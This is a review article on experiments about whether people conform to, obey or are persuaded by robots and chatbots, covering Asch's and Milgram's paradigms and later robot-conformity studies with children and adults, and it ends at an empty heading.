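# Do people conform to, obey or believe robots and chatbots? The experimental evidence

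## What are conformity, obedience and persuasion, and how are they measured?

Social influence is the effect that other people have on what a person thinks, says and does. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have studied whether machines have a similar effect. They test whether people will repeat a robot's plainly wrong answer (conformity), continue something they want to stop because a robot orders them to (obedience), or come to support a policy they opposed after a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot (persuasion). Most of these experiments take their design from the psychology of the 1950s and 1960s and replace a person with a robot or a chatbot. Researchers can therefore compare the machines' influence with the results of the older experiments.

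Conformity means changing one's answer or behaviour to match that of others, without being asked to. Obedience means doing what someone in a position of authority orders. Compliance is broader and means doing what one is asked or advised to do, whether or not the asker has authority. Persuasion means changing a person's belief, attitude or intention by communication. A person can conform or obey without believing anything new. For example, someone who repeats a robot's wrong answer may know the right one.

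### Asch's line task

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, devised the standard test of conformity, which his *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) describes in full. A male college student arrives for what he believes is a test of visual judgement. Other students are already waiting, and when they all sit down, the seat left for him is second to last in the order of answering. The experimenter puts up two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which is exactly as long as the single line. Each student in turn calls out a number, and the group repeats this for 18 pairs of cards in all.

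The other students are confederates who pose as participants but follow the experimenter's script. They answer the first two trials correctly, then all name the same wrong line on the third. They do this on 12 trials in the session, called the critical trials, which are the ones on which conformity can show. The line they name is off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, an error that people judging alone almost never make. Asch told the confederates to speak firmly but not to argue, look directly at the participant or feign surprise at his answers, so any pressure the participant felt came mostly from their unanimity.

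The 123 students who went through this answered incorrectly on 36.8% of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, had an error rate of 0.7%. On the six trials where the confederates answered correctly, the 123 students made three errors in 738 answers, so the presence of a group alone did not confuse them.

Papers on robots quote Asch's conformity rate as either 32% or 37%, and both figures come from his own reports. Bond and Smith (1996) explain in *Culture and Conformity*, their review of the line-task literature, that he published initial results in 1951 and the full programme in 1956. In Asch (1951), *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, participants answered correctly 68% of the time, so the error rate was 32%. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) use that figure in *Children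 conform, adults resist*, while Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) use 37% in *Humans Conform to Robots*. The 1956 monograph is the fuller report, so its 36.8% is the better baseline.

Asch's conformity rate is the share of answers, rather than of people, that went along with the majority. Of the 123 students, 29 never yielded, six yielded every time, and the median student yielded on three of 12 trials. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, objects that textbooks report the yielding and neglect the independence, which was more common. Asch himself wrote that the majority effect was not the strongest force, since most answers followed the evidence of the lines.

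Small changes to the set-up can greatly change the conformity rate. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that participants erred on 3.6% of critical trials when facing one opposing confederate, 13.6% when facing two and 31.8% when facing three. Adding more made little further difference, with error rates of 35.1% for four, 37.1% for seven and 31.2% for fifteen. Three confederates therefore produce almost as much conformity as eight, and over a third of the studies that Bond and Smith collected used exactly three.

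When one other person in the room answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Participants erred only 9% of the time even when the dissenter chose a line further off than the majority's. But when a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the same level as among participants who had never had a partner.

Vollmer and colleagues' summary of the literature says that people follow the group more when the lines are closer in length, making the answer more ambiguous, and tend to resist it when they can write their answers down privately. Asch tried to find an error so glaring that everybody would reject it, but some participants still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

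### Two reasons for going along

Asch interviewed every participant afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they had to hide. A few said they had gone along so as "not to spoil your results", a motive that concerns the experimenter more than the group. Psychologists would attribute this last kind of answer to demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment about what the researcher expects that change what participants do.

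In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined normative influence as influence to meet the expectations of others, and informational influence as influence to accept what others report as evidence about reality. A student shows normative conformity if he sees that line 3 is the match but says "1" because six people have just said "1" and he does not want to look odd. Deutsch and Gerard's example of informational influence used a measuring instrument instead of other people. Someone who judges one line in an optical illusion to be longer has good reason to change their mind after learning that an instrument that has never been wrong gives the opposite answer.

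They tested the distinction with 101 students, using a modified version of Asch's task. Some participants sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow participants. Everyone did the 18 trials twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, which gave 24 critical trials in total. Participants made an average of 7.1 errors that matched the group's when face to face, and 5.9 when behind partitions. The average rose to 12.5 in a further set of participants, who also sat behind partitions but could win theatre tickets if their group was among the most accurate. The chance of sharing a prize with strangers more than doubled the group's influence, even though giving in to the group made winning less likely.

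The 5.9 errors that remained behind the partitions look like informational influence, and Deutsch and Gerard largely interpreted them that way. That interpretation is uncertain because many participants did not realize their answers were anonymous. Comparing public with private answers has other weaknesses. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, which uses "compliance" for outward agreement without belief, notes that researchers have usually compared two different groups, which makes the test less sensitive. It adds that answering in private while everyone else answers aloud may change how a participant responds.

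Many researchers infer the motive from the task. They count any conformity as normative when the right answer is obvious and as informational when it is unclear. Vollmer and colleagues define the two terms this way. The inference is reasonable on average, but Asch's interviews showed that some of his participants sincerely concluded they had misperceived the lines, even though the right answer was obvious.

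Deutsch and Gerard remarked in an aside in their 1955 paper that the influence of a "measuring or computing machine" could hardly be normative, except very indirectly. If that also holds for robots and chatbots, people would not worry about disappointing them. They would follow a machine when they were unsure of the answer and when it seemed competent, and would ignore it when it was plainly wrong.

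### How well Asch's result has held up

Bond and Smith collected 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that it tended to be higher in countries with a collectivist culture, where people give more weight to their group's goals relative to their own. Results varied widely between individual replications. Two British psychologists, Perrin and Spencer, could not reproduce the effect with students around 1980 and called it a "child of its time", but other British, Belgian, Dutch and Portuguese experiments, published between 1981 and 1995, found results close to Asch's. Much of this variation may be due to chance. Bond and Smith calculated that one of Asch's early estimates had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

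The best recent test is *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), from the University of Bern, which placed each of 210 people in a room with five confederates and kept 202 for analysis. Participants erred on 33% of critical trials, and on 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. Franzen and Mader also report that the 44 strict replications in Bond and Smith's review averaged 25%, well below Asch's own figure. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Ušto and colleagues obtained 35.4% in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* adds that 59% of their participants conformed at least once, compared with about three quarters of Asch's, and that they conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

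Franzen and Mader then asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, with the confederates again answering in unison. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed. When the confederates said the opposite, 29% of participants still said that unions should have more power. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader compare this with the 33% from the line task, but the two numbers measure different things because nobody answered the political questions without pressure. The 38 points are the difference between answers under pressure to say yes and answers under pressure to say no, so the effect of either pressure alone must have been smaller on average. The answers also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

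Nearly all of this evidence comes from students. *The Limits of Conformity*, a conference abstract by Franzen and Wöhner, describes a follow-up with 201 people from the general population of Bern, who conformed almost as much as students had. They conformed less when the statements were extreme, and more when the confederates wore good clothes and had prestigious jobs. If status affects conformity among people, the status that participants give a robot probably matters too.

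A fair human baseline is therefore conformity on between a quarter and a third of critical trials, though the rate varies widely between samples. An experimenter who replaces the confederates with robots also needs a group with human confederates, tested in the same laboratory with the same lines. Without that group, a low conformity rate could be due to the robots or just to the participants.

### Milgram's orders

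Studies of obedience are modelled on the experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter by Uzelac and Yang, describes the set-up. A volunteer arrives for a study of learning and memory and takes the part of the teacher. A confederate plays the learner and sits in the next room with electrodes attached. The experimenter, in a grey lab coat, tells the teacher to press a switch on a shock generator whenever the learner gets an answer wrong, and to move up one switch each time. The generator has 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks are fake, but the teacher does not know that.

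In the first version, the learner banged on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315 volts, then stopped responding. Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four scripted prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. This well-known figure comes from that version only. Across Milgram's variations, the share ranged from 0% to 92.5%, depending on factors such as how close the learner was and whether the experimenter stayed in the room. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry later calculated an average of about 43% across all conditions.

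No ethics board would now allow the original procedure. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a milder one that stops at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who went past the protest continued to the end. He also screened out vulnerable volunteers and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their payment. In his study 70% were ready to go on after the protest, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching condition, and the difference was not statistically significant. Milgram's 65% figure is not comparable because it counts participants who reached 450 volts. When Doliński and colleagues used a procedure of this kind in Poland in 2015, only 10% of participants stopped early.

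So the behaviour replicates, at least up to 150 volts, but critics dispute Milgram's explanation. He thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop attending to the victim. His own recordings don't fit this explanation well, because participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer. Burger and two colleagues also found evidence against it in 2011. Participants became less willing to continue as the experimenter's prods became more forceful, and the prod that most resembled a direct order worked worst. Reicher, Haslam and Smith proposed an alternative called "engaged followership", in which participants identified with the experimenter's scientific aims and continued because they thought the research was worthwhile.

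If Milgram's participants were cooperating with science, then people who obey a robot in a university laboratory may be cooperating with the scientists who put it there. Vollmer and colleagues raise a similar possibility for conformity, that robots may pass on social pressure from their owners.

### Computers as social actors

The computers as social actors (CASA) hypothesis, which came out of experiments by Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues in the 1990s, competes directly with Deutsch and Gerard's aside. According to CASA, people automatically apply social rules to machines, without believing that the machine is a person. In one experiment, people rated a computer they had worked with more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when they filled it in on a different machine, as if they were being polite. In another, users applied gender stereotypes to computers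 with male and female voices.

According to Vollmer and colleagues, if CASA is true, people of any age should be sensitive to social pressure from robots and give in to it involuntarily. A group of robots that names the wrong line should then influence people much as a group of students does. Expertise should not protect people, because the response is supposed to be automatic. Researchers have since tested this prediction with groups of robots, and others have tried to replicate the original computer experiments.

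CASA and the informational view lead to the same predictions in many cases. Both imply that people will take a competent machine's advice on a hard question. They differ on whether people will follow a machine that is wrong about an easy question, and on whether it matters that the machine can "see" the answer.

### Three ways to measure influence

Asch measured conformity as the share of critical trials on which participants conformed. His student participants made an average of 4.41 errors in 12 critical trials, or 36.8%. This figure means little without a control group that judges the same lines alone, since people make mistakes on difficult material anyway. Checking which wrong answer participants gave also helps, because someone who picks line 2 after the group has said line 1 has made an error without copying the group.

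When a question has no right answer, researchers can measure conformity by comparing a participant's first and final answers. Salomons and colleagues had participants choose which of six whimsical drawings best fitted a given word, showed them what three robots had chosen, and let them choose again. On critical rounds, all three robots chose the same drawing, which differed from the participant's first choice. Because people also change their minds without outside influence, a control group chose twice without seeing the robots' first choices. For example, if participants switch to the robots' choice on 30% of critical rounds and the control group makes the same switch on 5%, the robots' influence is 25 percentage points.

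This second measure may understate influence, because it makes people commit to an answer before they hear from anyone else. Deutsch and Gerard found that commitment strongly protects against influence. Behind the partitions, participants who first wrote their judgement on a sheet that they signed and would hand in made 1.4 errors, compared with 5.9 without a commitment. Those who wrote it on an erasable pad that nobody else would see made 3.9. A switching rate is therefore not equivalent to a rate from Asch's task, even when the two percentages are similar.

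Studies of persuasion by chatbots mostly use an attitude scale. Participants talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, then rate their agreement with a statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated or reads a neutral text. If the first group averages 58 afterwards and the control group 50, the effect is eight points. Everyone may have shifted slightly, or a few people a long way, and someone who moves from 20 to 28 still disagrees, so an eight-point effect doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Participants answer in private rather than aloud in front of a group, which brings the scale closer to measuring belief than Asch's method. But participants who guess the purpose of the study can still change their answers to please the researcher, so in the best designs researchers ask again weeks later.

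## Do people go along with a group of robots that is plainly wrong?

Adults mostly don't go along with a group of robots that is plainly wrong. Researchers in New Zealand and Britain have tested adults on Asch's task with human confederates and with robots. In both countries, the human confederates swayed participants, but the robots had no measurable effect. Children aged seven to nine did follow robots, though far less often than some press coverage suggested. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small experiments with humanoid robots under 60 cm tall, so it may not apply to larger or more capable machines.

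### Lines and verbs with four robots

Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, recreated Asch's set-up with four Naos, humanoid robots 58 cm tall. Participants conformed to people but not to robots, both when judging lines and when choosing the past tense of English verbs. Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016), in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, give the full design and the numbers. The two papers share most of their authors, the robots, the tasks and the conditions, and Beckner and colleagues call theirs the first extension of Asch's method to language. The papers probably describe the same experiment, so the second should not be counted as a replication of the first.

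The participants were students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each took the last seat in a row facing a projection screen, and four confederates answered first. To make the robots comparable to the people, the researchers dressed each Nao differently, gave it the recorded voice of one of the actors who played the human confederates, and put it in that actor's seat. The robots turned their heads and greeted the participant on arrival. 23 students sat with people and 19 with robots, while two further groups of 18 did either the lines or the verbs alone.

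In the line task, half of the 30 scored rounds were easy, and half were ones that people in a pilot study had often got wrong. The confederates gave correct answers in three warm-up rounds, then named a wrong line every time. In the verb task, five verbs appeared on the screen, and each respondent read one out and gave its past tense. The confederates always added "-ed", even when that was wrong, as with "run". Everyone had a different verb, so to conform, a student often had to add "-ed" to a verb that no confederate had used yet.

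For verbs like "run", students used "-ed" in 6% of answers when working alone, 11% when sitting with robots and 27% when sitting with people. For verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%. On the easy lines, students with robots made slightly fewer errors than students alone (1% against 2%). The effect of people was statistically significant (p < .0001), but the effect of robots was not (p = .49). The standard error for the robot effect was larger than the estimate itself, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

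Both papers report more conformity on ambiguous items, but the verb figures suggest a more limited conclusion. Sitting with people added about 20 percentage points whether or not the verb was ambiguous. Ambiguous verbs got more "-ed" answers from everyone, including the students who had nobody to follow.

Students who followed people on the line task also tended to follow them on the verb task. Among students who sat with robots, there was almost no such link. Some people seem to be more easily swayed by groups than others, but the robots did not trigger that tendency.

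### Six robots answering in unison

Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, suspected that four robots were too few. They used six Sotas, tabletop humanoids 28 cm tall, with a seventh robot as host. Each of the 20 participants did three sessions of 18 trials. In one session the robots answered in turn and the participant came second to last, as in Asch's experiment. In another, all six robots answered at once and then looked at the participant, to make their unanimity more striking. In the remaining session the participant answered alone. The lines differed by only 1 to 3 mm and participants sat 180 cm from the display, so the robots' wrong answers were not plainly wrong.

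Participants felt more pressure when the robots answered in unison, although the average rating was still below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. They also got fewer lines right than when they were alone, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .07). The share of answers that matched the robots' error did not differ significantly between the sessions where the robots answered in unison and in turn (p = .24).

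Shiomi and Hagita's experiment suggests that synchronising the robots did not noticeably increase conformity. Other researchers cite it as evidence that people don't conform to robots, but it cannot establish that. The test compared two sessions that both included robots, with no figure for how often people would choose the same wrong line alone. Shiomi and Hagita also left out two participants who had made no errors in at least one session, and those two may have been the most resistant.

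In a second experiment, reported in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, Shiomi and Hagita (2019) had 54 new participants judge equally difficult lines with a group of two, four or six robots. People matched the wrong answers of six robots more often than those of two or four, and women did so more than men. Nobody judged the lines alone or with human confederates, so the experiment shows that six robots had more influence than four, but not how much influence either group had. The participants who faced six robots did not report feeling more influenced than the others. On a hard question, six agreeing judges are better evidence than two, so this may well be informational conformity.

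### Adults with Snap, Crackle and Pop

Vollmer and colleagues followed Asch's original experiment most closely, using his line lengths and 18 trials, 12 of them critical. In their first experiment, 60 adults aged 18 to 69 judged the lines alone, with three human confederates or with three Nao robots, 20 in each condition. The robots sat around a table with the participant, on plastic boxes that raised their faces. The experimenter called them Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with each while explaining the task. Each robot had its own voice pitch and eye colour, and all of them blinked and made small movements. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure.

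Vollmer and colleagues report their results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On the critical trials the coefficient was -1.64 for human peers (p < .00001) and 0.26 for robot peers (p = .48). These coefficients are hard to interpret without the number of errors, but the test statistics are precise enough to work that out. The counts below reproduce the published coefficients and standard errors for the critical trials in both experiments.

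| Who judged the lines | Critical answers | Wrong | Share wrong | Wrong answers that matched the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults alone | 240 | 2 | 0.8% | no group |
| Adults with three people | 240 | 35 | 14.6% | 29 |
| Adults with three robots | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | not given |
| Children alone | 252 | 34 | 13.5% | no group |
| Children with three robots | 264 | 65 | 24.6% | 48 |

Adults gave about six right answers for every wrong one when they sat with people, 39 when they sat with robots and 119 when they were alone. The two coefficients measure how far a group's log-odds lie from the average of all three groups, which is why the one for robots is positive even though adults made six errors with robots and only two alone. The p-value of .48 is therefore for the difference from that average, not from solitary judgement. Comparing the six errors directly with the two gives a p-value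 of about .3, so the conclusion still holds. People raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, and robots raised it by less than two, if at all.

Even the people had less influence than in earlier research, where participants usually erred on between a quarter and a third of critical trials. This may be partly because the television screen showed the lines closer together than Asch's cards did, which made them easier to compare. When people have so little influence, the smaller influence that robots might have is hard to detect. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that robots had less influence than people, but weaker evidence that robots had none.

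### What the children did

Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area. Of these, 21 judged the lines alone and 22 judged them with the robots. The robots lowered accuracy on the critical trials (log-odds -0.37, p = .002). According to the University of Plymouth's announcement of the study, the children who worked alone scored 87% and those with the robots scored 75%. The difference is a little over one extra mistake per child in 12 critical trials.

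Distraction from having robots in the room probably doesn't explain the children's errors. On the six trials where the robots answered correctly, children with robots did, if anything, slightly better than children alone. And of the 65 wrong answers that children with robots gave, 48 (74%) named the same line as the robots.

The children agreed with 48 of the robots' 264 unanimous wrong answers, or 18%. The 74% is easy to misread as this figure, and Bruce Bower's report on the study for *Science News* said that the children "agreed with three-quarters of the robots' unanimous, inaccurate answers". Even 18% overstates the robots' influence, because children also made mistakes when alone, and with only two wrong lines to choose from, about half of those mistakes would match the robots' by chance. Allowing for this leaves an effect of about 11 percentage points.

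The 74% is a share of answers, not of children. The 48 matching answers could have come from four children who copied the robots every time, or from all 22 children copying them about twice each. The published standard errors come from a model that treats all 264 answers as independent, although each child gave 12 of them. If a few very compliant children produced most of the effect, the p-value of .002 makes the result look more certain than it is.

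### Were the children following the robots or the adult?

Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with a group of human confederates, because it is hard to get children to play that part convincingly. They list this as a limitation. Without that condition, nobody can tell how much children yield to robots compared with classmates.

Other research suggests that children of this age also follow each other. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* summarises an experiment by Walker and Andrade, who used Asch's task with a majority of three classmates. They found that 85% of children aged 3 to 5 conformed, and 42% of those aged 6 to 8. These seem to be shares of children rather than of answers, so they cannot be compared with the 18%. But they make it plausible that age explains most of the difference between Vollmer's two experiments. Young children may go along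 with many kinds of group, including robots.

The children may instead have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had come to their school, introduced three robots by name and treated them as proper participants in an "eye test". A child could reasonably infer that the adult approved of the robots' answers. Vollmer and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but argue that it would still count as peer pressure, passed on by the robots.

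That reply answers the practical worry about robots in classrooms, where an adult will usually be in charge, but it is weaker as evidence about how children see robots. If the authority came from the experimenter, a talking box with the same introduction might have influenced the children as much as a Nao did. Having the experimenter leave the room, or openly doubt the robots, would help show whether the authority came from the experimenter or from the robots themselves.

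The children also gave all their answers aloud, so the experiment cannot show what they believed. Two studies with human majorities, both described in the same paper on 6-year-olds, suggest that children's public answers can differ from what they believe. Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in public than when they pointed in private. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris, children went along with adults who picked the wrong line, but relied on what they saw when they had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Children who repeated the robots' answers may also have known that those answers were wrong.

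The adults and children also received different instructions, which weakens the comparison between them. The adults' information sheet described the research as being about visual discrimination in humans and robots. An adult who heard a robot name the wrong line could therefore assume that the robots were being tested too and were not very good at the task. The children were told only that they were taking an eye test. This difference could explain some of the gap between the age groups.

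### One robot among people

*Adults still can't resist* (Qin and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to this work. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, describe it as a follow-up in which a single Nao was a minority in the group. Adults tended to conform both with human peers alone and when the robot was in the group. Some later papers cite the study as a case of people conforming to a group of robots, but the group included only one robot.

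The title claims more than such a design can easily support. When people and a robot all name the same wrong line, the pressure to conform may come entirely from the people. Conformity in a mixed group shows that including one robot does not remove that pressure. To show that the robot added pressure of its own, researchers would need to compare the mixed group with the same number of people and no robot.

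In Asch's experiments, participants erred about 14% of the time against two confederates and 32% against three. An error rate of about 32% against two people and a robot would mean that the robot had as much influence as a third person, while a rate of about 14% would mean that it added none. Comparing the mixed group with a participant who judges alone cannot distinguish these cases.

If a robot that disagreed with the majority reduced conformity, as human partners did in Asch's experiments, that would show that people can draw support from a robot when they already want to resist, but not that a robot can make them say something they think is false. Support is easier for a robot to provide, because participants can already see that its answer is right.

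*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that when one robot agrees with a person, another robot that disagrees has almost no influence, though the task had no right answers. Seventeen adults chose which of two keywords better described a set of pictures, heard the choices of two Furhats (robot heads with projected faces), and could then change their answer. They changed it in 15 of the 66 trials (22.7%) in which both robots disagreed with them, and in 1% to 3% of trials in which one robot disagreed and the other agreed.

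### Later work with children and teenagers

More recent studies mostly use tasks other than Asch's, and they suggest that children defer to robots less readily. In *Exploring Children's Strategies in Response to Robot's Advice During a Group Task* (Pusceddu, Sangineto and colleagues, 2025), children played a cooperative game with either a Nao or an iCub, a larger humanoid about the size of a young child. The robot sometimes gave wrong advice and apologised for its mistakes. The children usually kept the move they had already chosen, and they became less likely to follow the robot after it had made mistakes. The results did not differ significantly between the two robots.

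This was compliance with advice from one robot rather than conformity to a unanimous group, so it doesn't contradict the Plymouth result. It does suggest that children track how reliable a robot is. In the Plymouth experiment, the robots were wrong on two-thirds of the trials and never apologised. Nobody has reported whether the children's conformity declined as the errors accumulated.

In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) had a Nao robot lead an imitation game at school with 18 groups of four children and teenagers. The robot sometimes did something unconventional, to see who would copy it. Most participants said in a questionnaire that they had imitated the robot, but video recordings showed less imitation than they claimed. The researchers suspect that participants gave the answer they thought was right. If so, some of what looks like deference to a robot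 is a wish to please the adults who brought it, a concern that also applies to the Plymouth experiment.

Fewer studies have looked at teenagers. In González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, 22 secondary school students each worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat robot. After each student had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students accepted the wrong solution immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it.

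Only those first three conformed in anything like Asch's sense. The rest heard arguments, which seem to have moved them much more than the bare disagreement did. No student debated a person who defended the same error, so the study can't show that using a robot made a difference. Teenagers may well give up a correct proof when anyone, human or robot, argues against it fluently enough.

### Adults since 2018

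The largest Asch-type study with robots is Elson, Merino and Derrick (2022), *Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task*. In it, 119 students at an American university joined what looked like a video call with seven humanoid robots. Each robot in turn spoke its answer and displayed it on the screen, and the student answered last. Elson and colleagues conclude that some students conformed to the robots, though about 52% made no errors on the critical trials, compared with the 26% they quote for Asch's participants.

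The conclusion goes further than the design allows, because no students judged the lines without the robots. The researchers instead compared their results with Asch's published data, which came from people looking at printed cards some 70 years earlier. They also counted every wrong answer as conformity, whether or not it matched the robots'. Some errors may have occurred because lines are harder to judge on a web page, or because students taking part for course credit were careless. On average, 61% of the errors fell in the first half of the session, which could mean that students gradually stopped trusting the robots or that they were getting used to the task.

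Bernotat and colleagues planned a study that would fix several of these problems. Their 2023 paper describes an online version of Asch's task in which participants face one or three confederates, who are either people or industrial robot arms. This design would show whether three robots exert more pressure than one, as three people do. Participants would report how much pressure and stress they felt, how far they trusted the confederates and whether they believed the robots could perceive the lines. Using industrial arms would also test whether a humanlike body matters. The paper contains only the design and hypotheses, and no results seem to have appeared.

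Of the experiments covered here, only the Plymouth and New Zealand ones compare a group of robots with a group of people and with people judging alone. Both used Nao robots.

### Why did adults resist?

Researchers have offered many explanations. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) lists the lack of a social connection with the robots, differences in how humanlike people find them and the robots' lack of authority. Beckner and colleagues think that participants failed to see the robots as peers. On this view, people are swayed even by strangers they never speak to, simply because those strangers are human, but a robot would first have to become a peer, perhaps by chatting with the participant beforehand or behaving in more varied ways. The robots in these experiments did neither, apart from a greeting in the New Zealand experiment. Vollmer and colleagues add that the Naos may have been too small,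 and that adults might bond only with adult-sized robots. Several of Shiomi and Hagita's participants described the Sotas as cute.

A closely related explanation is that adults do not fear rejection by robots. A student who contradicts six classmates may look odd to people he will see again, but people don't expect three Nao robots to talk about them afterwards. Deutsch and Gerard's remark about computing machines implies this explanation, and it fits the New Zealand results well. The robots there had the same voices, seats and answers as the people, so hearing the wrong answers repeated was not enough to change what students said.

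It fits the children's results less easily. Vollmer suggested to Bower that children may see a robot as a social character, while adults see a machine. That would explain the age difference, but the experiment did not measure how either group saw the robots. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, found tentative signs that more humanlike features reduce children's trust in a robot's competence. So if children yield to robots because they find them humanlike, it is probably not because they think humanlike robots are more likely to be right.

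The remaining explanation is eyesight, since Vollmer and colleagues point out that they don't know how well participants thought the robots could see. If adults assumed that a Nao's cameras were poor, they had no reason to treat its answer as evidence about the lines. The adults' information sheet could only have strengthened that suspicion. Eyesight cannot explain the verb results, though, because knowing the past tense of "run" takes no vision. Students could still have doubted a robot's English, but they had no such reason to doubt native speakers who said "runned", and they did follow the native speakers.

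The verb results therefore favour the social explanations, at least where the right answer is obvious. They don't show what adults feel when they contradict a robot. Vollmer and colleagues interpret their result as a refinement of the CASA hypothesis, in which adults respond socially to machines but can inhibit the normative influence. Alternatively, the adults may have felt no such influence. Researchers would have to measure the pressure directly to distinguish these explanations, and only Shiomi and Hagita's 2016 experiment did so. Its participants reported fairly little pressure, and those who felt more of it did not make significantly more errors.

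Doubts about the robots' competence should matter more when participants are unsure of the answer. Salomons and colleagues did find that adults conformed to robots in a task without a right answer, and they attributed this to trust.

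## Do people follow a robot or an AI when the right answer is unclear?

People often follow a robot or an AI when they are unsure of the answer. How often they gave up their first answer ranged from 29% of critical rounds in a card game to about two-thirds of disagreements in a simulated drone mission. They seem to switch mainly because they think the machine may know better, and in most of the experiments they had no good way to check.

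Ambiguity removes the conflict that made Asch's task so uncomfortable. His participants could see which line matched, so most of those who went along with the group were saying something they had good reason to think false. When nobody can be sure of the answer, other people's answers are useful evidence, and agreeing with them needn't be dishonest. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but it seems to move when there is nothing to compare it with, and when people answered together, their estimates drifted towards the group's average. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) describes a replication by Bovard in which participants still gave the group's answer when they did the task alone 28 days later. They had apparently come to believe it, as one would expect if the conformity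 was informational.

### A picture game with three toy robots

Salomons and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found no conformity to robots because the robots' answers were obviously false. In their 2018 experiment, participants matched pictures to words in a task based on the card game Dixit. Each participant played 20 rounds at a table with three MyKeepon robots, snowman-shaped toys 15 cm tall, each with its own name, voice and clothes. After everyone had made a first choice, a screen showed how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen it. The participant could then keep or change their choice. Afterwards, a fourth robot on the screen announced the "correct" card, and everyone's final choice appeared with their name. Fifteen people played this way, and 15 were in the control group.

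In the six critical rounds, the robots always agreed on a plausible card, and they stayed silent so that they could not persuade anyone by speaking. Participants switched in 26 of 90 critical answers (28.9%), compared with 5 of 90 (5.6%) in the control group (p = .002). Ten of the 15 participants switched at least once.

The switching rate that Salomons and colleagues report is not comparable with the 37% that Asch observed, although they describe the two as similar. Nobody played the game with three people instead of robots, so the experiment can't show whether the robots had more or less influence than people would have had.

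In one critical round the word was "control", and every participant chose the same card, a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. The 26 switches all came from the other five rounds, at a rate of 35%. Salomons and colleagues take the lack of switching in the "control" round as a sign that peer pressure alone would not make people conform to robots. But this was only one round, and it came fifth among the six critical rounds. The robots' card was wrong in three of the six, so by then everyone had seen them fail at least once. Participants may have ignored the robots because the picture was clear, or because they no longer trusted them.

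Participants seemed to lose trust in the robots after being misled. When switching to the robots' answer turned out to be right, they switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time, compared with 29% when it turned out to be wrong. Of the people who had been misled, 56% never followed the robots again. These percentages come from at most 26 switches, so the difference could be due to chance, but several participants gave the same explanation, including one who wrote that the robots were "mostly wrong anyway".

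The researchers explain their results in terms of truth and trust, two ideas from the psychologists Hodges and Geyer. Truth means how sure people are of their own answer and how much they want to get it right, and trust means how much they believe in the others' ability. Asch's students were sure of what they saw but also trusted their fellow students, so they wavered. Someone who watches robots name the wrong line is just as sure but trusts the robots less, so the robots have no effect. In the picture game, people are unsure of their own answers, so even a little trust can sway them.

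On this account, uncertainty alone is not enough to make people follow a robot, which helps explain a result from New Zealand. Students there did not measurably follow Nao robots on the past tense of verbs such as "dive", even though both "dived" and "dove" are acceptable. They presumably trusted their own English more than a robot's. *Mind in the Machine* reaches a similar view from earlier studies, in which conformity depended more on the task's difficulty and the agent's apparent competence than on whether the agent was a person, a robot or a computer.

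### Did the robots exert pressure too?

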